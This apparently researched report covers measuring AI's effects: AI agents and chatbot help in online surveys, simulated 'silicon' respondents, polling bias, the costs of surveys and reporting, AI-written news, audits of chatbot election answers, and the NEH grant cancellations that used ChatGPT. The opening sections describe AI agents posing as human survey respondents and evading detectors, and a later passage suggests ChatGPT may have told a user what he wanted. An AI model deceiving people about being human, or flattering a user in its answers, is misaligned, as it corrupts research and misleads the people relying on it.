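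Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about Westwood in *Reply to Westwood*, objecting that nobody can reproduce his result because he withheld his code. They also argue that passing one survey is not the same as staying undetected in a panel, where an agent would need an accepted identity, a credible history and behavior that does not stand out over many surveys. PNAS rejected their reply in May 2026 and they published it themselves, disclosing that Gordon is a co-author and that David Rothschild once advised Prolific.

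Both sides can justify their secrecy, since publishing a detector would help people evade it and publishing an agent would help people commit fraud. An independent laboratory could keep both confidential and test the agents against the detectors. The journal review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* points out that nobody has independently validated the platforms' defenses against determined attackers.

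Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) reported higher figures in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried their tests on AI agents and on people they had verified in person, and 2.4% of the verified people failed. They then surveyed respondents on seven platforms, where failure rates ranged from 6% to 41%. The Association for Psychological Science gives rates of 6% for Prolific, 10% for CloudResearch, a rival supplier, and 40% for Mechanical Turk.

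If every agent fails these tests, and people online fail as rarely as people tested in person, then about 3.7% of Prolific's respondents were agents:

(0.06 − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024) ≈ 0.037.

Prolific's own study put the share at 1% or less, but a bored person at home may fail more often than one sitting near a researcher. If 6% of its human respondents failed out of boredom, Prolific might have had no agents. In both studies, Mechanical Turk was far worse than Prolific, so the choice of supplier matters a lot.

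Other apparent sightings of bots have proved weaker than they looked. Researchers had reported possible bots in one of their own Prolific datasets, but they concede in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that the statistical signs they used could not establish that bots were present. Leib Litman, who has a commercial interest as a co-founder of CloudResearch, investigated Mechanical Turk accounts with a record of bad data. When shown pictures of objects such as an eggplant, 96% of these respondents used the Indian English name. He then interviewed suspected bots by video and found that they were people, many of whom spoke little English and wanted the money.

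People who give bogus answers are hard to exclude too. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that no single method Pew tried removed them reliably. According to *Pew finds no simple way to remove bogus respondents from online polls* (2026), Pew tested attention-check questions, an automated screening service and matching against voter files on a November 2024 survey of 11,114 US adults.

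### People who ask a chatbot for the answer

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) measured AI help with answers without relying on a detector. It matched 712,930 submissions on one research platform to ChatGPT histories donated by the workers who made them. AI help appeared in only 1% of submissions, with no detectable increase over more than three years, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of it. These workers nearly always got paid, even when the instructions prohibited AI. Half of the assisted submissions involved closed questions, which the platform's detector for written answers does not cover.

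The true rate could be higher, because people who often cheat may not donate their chat histories and ChatGPT's records don't show help from other chatbots. It could also be lower across the whole platform, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT weekly. The review of AI contamination cites a reported AI use rate of nearly one third in text-heavy online tasks, which give people more reason to seek help than tick-box questions do.

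Prohibiting AI use is a weak remedy, since asking people not to use it had comparatively little effect in the experiments in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). More encouragingly, the AI browser agents in the same study often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. Detection works against casual use, but *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found existing text detectors much less reliable against more elaborate use.

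For someone studying disempowerment, respondents' use of chatbots is partly a finding. If a man asks ChatGPT what to think about a new tax and reports its answer, the survey misses the opinion he would have formed alone but may record the one he will act on. Researchers could separate the two by randomly assigning some people to an interviewer at home and others to a web form they complete alone. A lasting difference between the groups would be a reason to ask whether chatbots were shaping the answers, although people also answer interviewers differently for reasons that predate chatbots, such as embarrassment.

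### Replacing respondents with simulations

Some companies have replaced human respondents with language models. In this method, called "silicon sampling", a model is given a description of an imaginary person, such as a 34-year-old woman in Ohio who votes Republican, and predicts how she would answer a question. Repeating this for 1,000 descriptions produces results that look like a poll's.

Such simulations are hard to test because a model may have read the real results during training. Forecasting the US midterm elections of November 2026 avoided this problem. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* used a GPT-6 model to simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 states. The study fixed its forecasts five weeks before the vote and compared them with that day's polling averages.

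| 14 Senate races, five weeks ahead | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 | 10 |

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from this result, but the election returns are public. The polls' advantage is modest for a sample of 14 races. Verasight also used human survey data in the simulation, matching its simulated voters to Pew's 2026 figures on party identification.

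A simulation of the national House vote erred in the other direction, toward the Democrats. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) estimated a Democratic lead of 18.7 points when the polling average was 8.7, and took the difference as a sign of leftward bias. But Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, reported that the Democrats were on track to win by about 14 points. The simulation therefore overstated their lead by about 5 points, and the polls understated it by about the same amount. Because the two simulations erred toward different parties, users cannot simply subtract a known bias.

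The human polls also shared an error. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five pollsters' final surveys in close Senate races and found average errors from 2.10 to 7.15 points. Every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats. Morris, who also co-wrote the Verasight report, mainly blames the pollsters' assumptions about who would vote. The election revealed that mistake within days, but surveys about trust in AI can't be checked against a vote.

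Simulations do much worse on unfamiliar questions. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), a study for Verasight, tested an elaborate simulation on 16 questions. The simulation was off by about 2 points on presidential approval and voting intention, which pollsters have asked about thousands of times, but by 12.8 points on awareness of recent events in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Questions about a new attitude toward AI would also be unfamiliar, at least until enough real people had answered them.

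Errors within groups are larger and less predictable. Verasight's simulated Democrats and Republicans were too alike, while Pew's tests found the reverse. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. The accompanying summary, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), lists Republicans and Black adults among the groups that the simulations got most wrong.

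*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) shows that a simulated population can match real answers to each question even when its members' full sets of answers don't resemble those of any real person. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with a major US survey on 52 attitudes and found that the simulated beliefs were too tightly linked. Real people more often combine opinions that don't usually go together. A researcher who used simulated people to learn which voters might resist handing decisions to AI could therefore easily miss an unexpected alliance.

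Gallup is testing simulations that the company Simile builds from long interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's probability panel. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter say that Gallup won't use the simulations for its published population estimates. They think the simulations could be useful for trying out draft questions, and they plan to measure how fast the predictions go out of date, which will require asking real people again.

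### How 1,000 answers can check 250,000

Cheap surveys can collect a huge number of answers, which can make them look more reliable than they are. In early 2021, three online surveys asked Americans whether they had been vaccinated against COVID-19. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared the answers with the government's count of people who had received a first dose.

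| Survey | Answers | How it found people | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Invitations to Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 per round | Texts and emails to random households with contact details on file | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 per round | A panel recruited by post from random addresses | 4.2 points |

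Both large surveys invited people at random, so neither was an opt-in panel, but the lists they drew from were incomplete. Ipsos recruited from a nearly complete list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to panel members who lacked them. In the Facebook survey, the share of adults without a college degree was nearly 20 percentage points too low, and the survey did not correct for education. The Census Bureau corrected for education and race, but its estimate was still more than 10 percentage points too high.

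The statistician Xiao-Li Meng, one of Bradley's co-authors, had worked out how such errors arise in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*. Let f be the share of the population that answers, r the correlation between answering and the answer itself, and σ the spread of opinion, which is 0.5 for an evenly split yes-or-no question. The survey's error is

r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

A simple random sample of n people has a typical error of about σ/√n. Setting the two equal gives the size of the random sample that would do equally well:

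n_eff = [f/(1 − f)] / r².

Suppose 250,000 of 250 million people answer, so f is 0.001, and r is only 0.005. Then n_eff is about 40. Even this small correlation has a large effect because so few people answer. If half the population agrees with a statement, an r of 0.005 means that about 116 in every 100,000 people who agree take part, compared with 84 in every 100,000 who disagree. The survey collects 145,000 answers from people who agree and 105,000 from people who disagree, so it shows 58% agreement instead of 50%. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points.

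Paying for more answers from the same source would hardly help. With the same imbalance between the two sides, the first 1,000 answers are about as accurate as 39 random ones, and the other 249,000 add the equivalent of roughly one more. A random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3 points, small enough to detect an 8-point error but not a 1-point error. It would also include only about 20 people per state, so the large survey may still be useful for local detail once someone has corrected its overall level.

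In April 2021, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly answers were less informative than answers from a random sample of 10 people. Meng had earlier calculated that 2.3 million answers about voting for Donald Trump in 2016 would be about as informative as a random sample of 400.

A biased survey can get the trend wrong as well as the level, because its bias can change over time. In the two large vaccination surveys, errors grew from a few percentage points in January to double digits in May, so both overstated how fast uptake was rising. An opt-in survey of how many people rely on AI could likewise overstate growth if heavy AI users became more likely to answer.

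Small surveys can also be wrong. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the official count. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 34 surveys in Germany missed the vaccination benchmark by a median of 9.8 points. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that a designed survey in India with a median of 2,700 respondents was off by 14 points on average, while a Facebook-based survey almost ten times its size was off by 37. Researchers could discover all these errors because health authorities had counted the doses. No such count exists for attitudes, so the best available check is a second survey that makes it hard to miss people or fake respondents.

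Such checks on AI already exist. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI (2026) surveyed 2,015 US adults about AI through the Ipsos panel that Axios had used. The questionnaire included a fictitious AI service, and Ipsos removed respondents who claimed to use it.

### What an interview costs

Published prices differ by a factor of several hundred, partly because they buy different things.

| Method | Basis of the figure | Cost per completed interview |
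|---|---|---|
| Online | 15,000 interviews on Verasight's panel | $4.30 to $4.70 |
| Online, after quality checks | Prolific's comparison of suppliers | $8.26 from direct panels, $74.43 from marketplaces |
| Letter, then mostly a web form | General Social Survey, 2026 plan, all activities | About $2,000 |
| Long home interview, with some web answers | General Social Survey, earlier plan, all activities | $2,800 to $3,200 |

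The Prolific figures come from *The AI agent debate in online research* by Bradley (2026), the company's chief executive, who has an interest in showing that direct panels like Prolific's are good value. The very low prices also don't apply to every online survey. According to QOSHE's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026), one supplier charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, or at least $20 per person.

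The two higher figures come from dividing a survey's whole budget by its planned number of interviews, so they include the cost of writing the questions, archiving the data and helping researchers use it. They therefore overstate the cost of an additional interview. The official US labor survey, at about $150 a month per responding household, is a better guide to the cost of employing interviewers, but its questions take much less time to answer. If a home interview did cost $3,000, interviewing 1,000 people once a year would cost $3 million a year.

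### Keeping the General Social Survey going

Since 1972, Americans have answered General Social Survey questions about subjects such as work, trust and happiness. Traditionally, an interviewer spends 90 to 120 minutes in a respondent's home, including 45 minutes on core questions that allow comparisons over decades. The National Science Foundation's *General Social Survey Competition* reports 34 in-person surveys with response rates above 50%. Barrie and Cerina used the General Social Survey to show that simulated beliefs were too tidy, so it provides a baseline for judging AI models as well as people.

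To save money, the survey now sends letters asking people to answer online first. The foundation originally planned to spend $14 million to $16 million on the 2026 and 2028 rounds, with 2,500 people in each. It then awarded just under $8 million for two years from September 2025, according to the grant database HigherGov. That is about the same amount per round, but the online-first approach has raised the target to 4,000 people. The organizers ran randomized comparisons of web and face-to-face answers in 2022 and 2024 before the switch, much as BLS hopes to do with its household survey.

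This survey is adopting AI too. Its 2026 plan includes using AI to analyze open-ended answers, support interviewers and help people who use the data. Random selection by address still makes it hard for machines to enroll in large numbers, but a person answering at home can now ask a chatbot for help without an interviewer seeing it. An analyst who wants a non-AI channel would have to rely on the interviewer-led part of the sample and have people classify the open-ended answers.

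The award costs just over one cent per US resident a year, but its renewal is in doubt. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included no money for the directorate that funds the survey. McMurray (2026) reports in *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science* that the foundation announced $1.5 billion in new funding opportunities in August 2026, none of them from that directorate. A spokesperson said the directorate had not shut down, but a former program director said it had frozen hiring and was not replacing staff who left. The current award ends in August 2027, before the 2028 round.

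## Newspaper reporting and human checks of AI news answers

Reporters sometimes find out things that nobody would have known to ask about in a survey, because they visit places, persuade people to talk and obtain documents whose owners did not want to publish them. An AI system can search text much faster than a reporter, but it starts from what people have already written. American newspapers employ far fewer people than they did twenty years ago, and some of their writers now use AI. Journalists have also begun checking chatbots' answers about the news.

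### How reporters exposed a faulty accounting system

Britain's Post Office scandal is a good example of what reporting can add, although the software was not AI. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office made its branches keep their accounts on Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to repay any shortfall that Horizon showed. Some shortfalls were software errors, but courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offenses in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

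Someone analyzing the written record in 2008 would probably have concluded that many subpostmasters were thieves. The accounts showed missing money, the Post Office's investigators relied on the same accounts, and many defendants had pleaded guilty hoping to avoid prison. The evidence looked consistent because nearly all of it depended on Horizon.

A subpostmaster, Alan Bates, had contacted the trade magazine Computer Weekly some years earlier. After a second subpostmaster, Lee Castleton, got in touch, the reporter Rebecca Thomson looked for others, and in May 2009 she published the stories of seven. None could prove that the software was at fault. But the Post Office had told several of them that nobody else was having such trouble, and Thomson's article showed that this was false.

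Stronger evidence came in 2015 from Richard Roll, who had worked on Horizon at Fujitsu. He told the BBC that staff there could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. Bates and more than 500 others brought a case to the High Court, which ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls. Appeal judges then began to quash convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more. As with Argentina's price index, outsiders revealed the problem years before anyone corrected it.

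### What an investigation costs

Newspapers rarely publish the cost of an investigation, but the economist James Hamilton reconstructed the cost of one in *Democracy's Detectives* (2016). A 2008 series in the News & Observer of Raleigh, North Carolina, showed that people on probation had committed murders while the state failed to supervise them properly. The series cost the paper about $216,500. Hamilton estimated that the reforms that followed were worth $287 for every dollar the paper had spent, mostly because they prevented murders.

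That ratio depends on attributing a single year's fall in murders to the reforms, and on the dollar value Hamilton put on a life. He also chose a series that led to reform, and many investigations don't lead to any. But even if he overestimated the benefit tenfold, it would still far exceed the cost. The newspaper received little of that benefit, which helps explain why such investigations are scarce.

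Ordinary reporting is cheaper. Median pay for US reporters was about $60,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If pay makes up 70% of what an employer spends on a worker, roughly the average for private firms, a reporter costs about $86,000 a year, not counting editors or lawyers.

### How many newspapers are left

Researchers at Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism track local news outlets county by county. About 5,400 newspapers remain in the United States, down from nearly 9,000 in 2004, according to the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). Nearly 900 are dailies, which Medill defines as papers that publish at least three times a week. Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 newspapers closed, most of them small, as advertising revenue fell and newsprint prices rose nearly 18%.

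These closures helped raise the number of counties without a professional, locally based news source by 26 in a year, to 238. Another 1,524 counties had only one source in 2025, according to PRSA's *As Newspapers Close, News Deserts Expand, Report Finds* (2025).

Counting newspapers understates the loss, because the surviving papers have also shrunk. The number of papers has fallen by about 40%, but Fortune (2025) reported that newspaper jobs had fallen by 75% since 2005, from 365,460 to 91,550. The job figures include printers and advertising staff, so they do not show exactly how many reporters have gone. The Southern Illinoisan, a regional paper, has three news reporters for an area that the Local News Initiative compares to Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. A former reporter there says that nobody routinely visits the outlying counties.

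New outlets partly replace those that close. The Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) counts 287 local startups since 2022. In southern Illinois, a press foundation and a university journalism school used a $100,000 grant to start a nonprofit that aims to employ students and freelancers. The grant would pay for little more than one full-time reporter for a year. Placing one reporter in each of the 238 counties without local news would cost about $20 million a year, or 6 cents per US resident. This is less than a third of what the Bureau of Labor Statistics spends on the household survey. However, a reporter working alone could rarely take on an investigation as long as the one in Raleigh.

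### Borrowing costs after a newspaper closes

Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing Dies in Darkness?*, measured how newspaper closures affect the interest that local governments pay on their bonds. They compared counties where a newspaper closed between 1996 and 2015 with similar counties, including neighboring ones, where none did. After a closure, borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points. On a $65 million bond issue, an extra 0.1 points costs $65,000 a year, or $650,000 over ten years, enough to employ a reporter for more than seven years.

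Newspapers tend to close in places with weak economies, where lenders might charge local governments more anyway. Comparing neighboring counties removes part of this problem. Gao and colleagues also used the spread of Craigslist, a free classified advertising website, which took revenue from newspapers for reasons largely unrelated to local government debt. They found that closures went along with higher government wages and larger deficits, as one would expect if officials were less careful when fewer people were watching.

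The result may not hold today, because the data end in 2015, before software could read every council's budget and minutes for a lender at little cost. If lenders mainly lost reporters who read public documents, AI could replace much of that work, but not a reporter whom a town accountant trusts enough to tell about a hidden debt. The study cannot show which loss mattered more because it measures borrowing costs, not what the reporters did.

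### Where AI has entered the newspaper

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI writes at least part of about 9% of US news articles. The researchers used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram labeled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and about 4% as mixed.

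The rate of AI text was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It also varied by owner, from under 1% at some newspaper groups to over 15% at others. Weather articles had the highest rate of any topic, at 27.7%, while the rate for crime and law was 5.2%. AI text is more common in small papers, which are often a county's only source of news, but less common in crime and law articles, the kind most likely to reveal an abuse of power.

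Readers seldom know when a newspaper has used AI. Russell and colleagues manually checked 200 articles that a detector had flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed it. Twelve of the newspapers had a public policy allowing AI, two had one prohibiting it, and the other 186 had none. The two flagged articles from papers that prohibit AI could be detector errors or breaches of the rules.

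People also checked the facts in 100 articles that the detector had labeled AI-generated and 100 that it had labeled human-written. They found at least one invented claim, such as a fabricated quote or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the AI-labeled articles and 5% of the others. This is more worrying than the 9%, because readers cannot spot a false quote and ignore it as they can clumsy prose. AI may not have caused every error, since a newspaper that publishes unedited AI text may also be careless in other ways.

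Since August 2, 2026, a European Union law has required publishers to disclose some AI-generated text. Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) explains that the rule covers text published to inform the public. Publishers are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Most established newspapers can meet that condition, so the law will not give readers a better measure of how much AI they use.

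### Why the 9% figure is an AI-produced account

Pangram classified the articles, and a language model sorted them by topic; its labels matched human raters' 77% of the time. Nobody watched these reporters write or asked them how they had written the articles. Anyone who cites the 9% as evidence of AI's influence on the news is therefore relying on one AI system to identify the output of others. Two of the paper's authors had also developed Pangram.

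False alarms are the easier error to test for, because articles from before ChatGPT are almost certainly human work. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, or 0.1%. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be false alarms. However, those opinion pieces came from three national newspapers, so they are a poor guide to how Pangram treats a local weather report, which may sound mechanical because a person wrote it from a template.

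AI text that a detector misses is harder to find because no comparable collection of newspaper articles exists in which every use of AI is known. Russell and colleagues ran a second commercial detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles. It agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's human labels but only 78.4% of its AI labels. If those rates applied to all 186,507 articles, GPTZero would flag about 8.6% of them, close to Pangram's share, but Pangram would have labeled about one in six of those flagged articles human-written. Both detectors could also miss AI text that a person had edited well.

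This makes a trend even harder to interpret. Russell and colleagues plan to update their figures periodically. If a later count were 7%, newspapers might be using less AI, or newer models might be harder to detect. To tell which, researchers could ask the writers of a random sample of articles how they wrote them, and compare the answers with records from the newspaper's editing software. Some writers would lie, but for reasons unrelated to the detector's mistakes.

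The detector also examines only the writing. If a reporter attends a council meeting and has AI turn her notes into an article, the facts still come from a person who was there. Conversely, one article that Pangram labeled human-written contained a quote that looked AI-generated, probably because the source had sent the reporter a statement written with AI.

Using AI to choose what to report on would be harder to notice than either. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of about 200 publications, argues that newsrooms gradually hand editorial judgment to language models without deciding to do so. For example, a model might rank the day's tips, and an editor in a hurry might read only the first ten. People would still report and write every article, but the newspaper would overlook whatever the model ranked low. The paper argues mostly from other people's case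 studies and interviews, and does not estimate how often newsrooms hand over judgment in this way.

The usual safeguard is to require an editor to approve everything. Agnes Stenbom Swedling, who works on AI for the Nordic media company Schibsted, doubts that this can last. In *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?*, she argues that supervision does not keep up with large, personalized news services, and that editors end up blamed for errors they could not have prevented. She proposes that AI agents read company filings and flag unusual patterns, while reporters judge what matters and interview people.

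She also rejects a return to newsrooms without AI, because they would serve mainly readers who can afford premium journalism. This is a serious objection to keeping all of journalism free of AI, but a much weaker one to having people conduct the interviews and choose the stories. A newspaper that saves money by using AI for weather reports could spend it on that work, though it could also just cut staff.

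### How journalists graded chatbots' news answers

About 10% of people in an international survey use chatbots for news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The chatbots rewrite other people's reporting and can introduce errors that weren't in the original article.

The largest test of such answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about current affairs in 14 languages, then graded more than 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

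Expert journalists graded the answers in their own languages, which is hard to arrange any other way. But broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences and want AI companies to credit their work, so they have a motive to grade sourcing strictly. That motive probably affects the accuracy figure less. The test was also narrower than the number of answers suggests, because the broadcasters shared 30 core questions, according to Radiodays Europe. Repeating those questions across countries shows that the problem is not confined to one language, but gives little evidence about subjects outside the list.

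The EBU reported improvement since an earlier BBC study. Newer models have replaced the ones the EBU tested, but in July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 results. The 45% figure therefore describes products from 2025 and may be too high for current ones.

### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several groups tested what chatbots tell voters. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to run one of the largest tests. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that by late October Dewey Digital had collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races.

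In an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9% stated a fact that was wrong or outdated. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. About one in three of Claude's answers contained errors, compared with about one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

Gardner's announcement leaves out the size of the October sample and whether people or software graded it. If a language model did the grading, the 13.9% figure would also come from AI.

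For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides for an address in every US county and analyzed more than 3,000 of the guides. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Chatbots often took these errors from websites that appeared to be partly AI-made, which suggests that mistakes can pass from one AI system to another.

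The company Forum AI also tested four chatbots with more than 3,100 questions on a range of news topics, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Its results look far worse than those of the other tests, and much of the difference comes from what each test counted as a failure.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
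|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | Any significant problem | 45% |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | Major accuracy problem | 20% |
| Forum AI, May 2026, election questions | Failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| Forum AI, May 2026, election questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026, voting logistics | A wrong or outdated fact | 13.9% |
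| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026, voting logistics | An answer that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

In all three tests, the broader definition more than doubled the failure rate. The tests that produced the 45% figure in 2025 and the 13.9% figure in 2026 used different questions, products and standards, so the drop does not show that chatbots became three times as reliable. Measuring progress would require repeating the same test.

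### How much an audit can cover

The Post cites a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. If that is right and each asked one question, chatbots gave more than 100 million answers. Innovating for the Public Good expected to collect about 300,000 answers by the end of its study, less than 0.3% of that total.

As in opinion surveys, how the researchers chose the sample matters more than the small share it covers. Dewey Digital took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people type into a search engine. People often tell a chatbot more about themselves than they tell a search engine and ask it follow-up questions, and the chatbot may adjust its answer to earlier conversations. Only the AI companies, or users who donate their chats, can supply a random sample of real exchanges.

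Local detail is expensive to cover as well. Asking seven products 20 questions about each of roughly 3,100 counties, in English and Spanish, would produce 868,000 answers. At three minutes each, having people check them all would take about 22 workers a full year and cost $1.9 million at a reporter's rate. Software could compare dates and addresses with official lists much more cheaply, leaving people to check a sample and the answers that need judgment.

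AI answers might also change before people finish checking them. CyberScoop reported that between two rounds of a study by States United, a nonprofit that works on elections, Google's AI suddenly stopped summarizing election information in private browsing mode and gave only links. States United's *AI and Elections* found that answers were becoming more accurate but remained incomplete and inconsistent. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for continuous monitoring instead of occasional studies. This would catch sudden changes if the monitors kept some questions secret, so that companies could not correct only the answers being checked.

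An audit of chatbot answers does not show how those answers affect the people who read them. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an experiment that tested this. People who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the web. A chatbot can therefore make many mistakes and still leave its users no worse informed than a web search would. The experiment measured knowledge of national issues, for which good sources are plentiful, so it is less reassuring about a county election.

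Chatbots depend heavily on newspapers for local subjects. In Gardner's figures, local and regional news outlets made up 17% of the sources the seven products cited, compared with 10.8% for national outlets. For questions based on attacks against candidates, the local share rose to 31%. Visits to local newspapers' websites have fallen by 50%, according to Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). This drop leaves the papers with less advertising income to pay for the reporting that chatbots use. When a county's last newspaper closes, chatbots and the people who check their answers lose the same source. Those people can still look up a voting deadline at the election office, but they have little to compare with an answer about how a candidate behaved in office.

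## Court records

A judge can order a company to hand over internal emails that it could refuse to give a reporter. In the discovery stage of a US civil case, each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before the trial, in depositions. Witnesses who lie risk prosecution, and each side has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's account. Courts keep the file, so people can go back to it years later with new questions.

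Courts failed Britain's subpostmasters for a long time. English courts presumed that a computer worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it didn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence about the Horizon accounting system. The subpostmasters obtained it only once they could afford a group lawsuit. A court can therefore record a computer's error as fact if the person it harms can't afford to contest it.

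### The grants that ChatGPT helped to cancel

In early April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars, writers and institutions learned that they had lost grants worth over $100 million in total from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency. The termination letters carried the name of the agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald. They gave the president's agenda as a reason and did not mention AI. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant holders sued.

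Judges normally review such a decision using the agency's own record of how it was made. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which explained how the grants were chosen. In December 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete and ordered a thorough search, which produced about 3,700 more. The government tried to withhold some of them as confidential legal communications. McMahon's February *Opinion and Order* (2026) rejected its claims over the 96 documents still in dispute, 36 of which did not involve a lawyer.

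Documents and depositions described in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) show that two young staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting unit, had taken over the review. One of them, Justin Fox, used ChatGPT to look for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) in grants that NEH staff had not flagged. According to an exhibit list from ACLS (2026), one of the plaintiffs, he submitted 1,162 short grant descriptions and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to answer yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters.

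Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and testified that he was unsure how it interpreted the term. ChatGPT labeled two projects as DEI: an effort to recover damaged ancient Jewish writings, and a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. McDonald testified that he had not known about ChatGPT, and he disagreed with several of its explanations when lawyers showed them to him. He had emailed a request that DOGE spare grants with no DEI component, but told Fox in the same email, "it's your decision". Fox and his colleague rejected the request. DOGE staff typed McDonald's signature on the termination letters and sent them.

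This is close to the evidence a study of disempowerment would need. A researcher who counted signed letters would have recorded more than 1,400 decisions by the head of the agency. The emails and sworn testimony showed that he had little say in them and identified the people who did.

The court records do not show that ChatGPT made the decisions. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 of those awarded under the previous president, so roughly 97% would have been cancelled whatever ChatGPT answered. ChatGPT may have supplied reasons for a decision that people had largely made already. McMahon suggests that it may have inferred which answers Fox wanted. This is plausible, but nobody tested it in court. Outsiders could test it because the plaintiffs published the prompt and the answers, but the same version of ChatGPT might no longer be available.

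The compelled evidence changed the legal result. In July 2025, before discovery, McMahon temporarily blocked the terminations on free-speech grounds but was not persuaded that DOGE had acted without legal authority. In May 2026 she ruled that DOGE had lacked that authority. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that she also found the terminations unconstitutional and permanently blocked the government from enforcing them. The public learned about ChatGPT's role some 11 months after the letters went out, which is slow for a newspaper but much faster than in the Post Office case.

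### What a court learns and the public doesn't

Most of what the two sides exchange in discovery never becomes public. After the plaintiffs put about 25 hours of deposition video online, the government reported harassment and death threats against witnesses, and McMahon ordered the videos taken down. Ten days later she let the plaintiffs repost them. McMahon's March *Opinion and Order* (2026) explains that the public's presumed right of access covers documents properly filed with the court that could influence its ruling, not material that merely passes between the parties. The videos became public because the plaintiffs wanted to publish them and the government had not marked those parts of the testimony confidential. If both sides had wanted to keep the videos private, the public would have seen only the excerpts attached to their motions.

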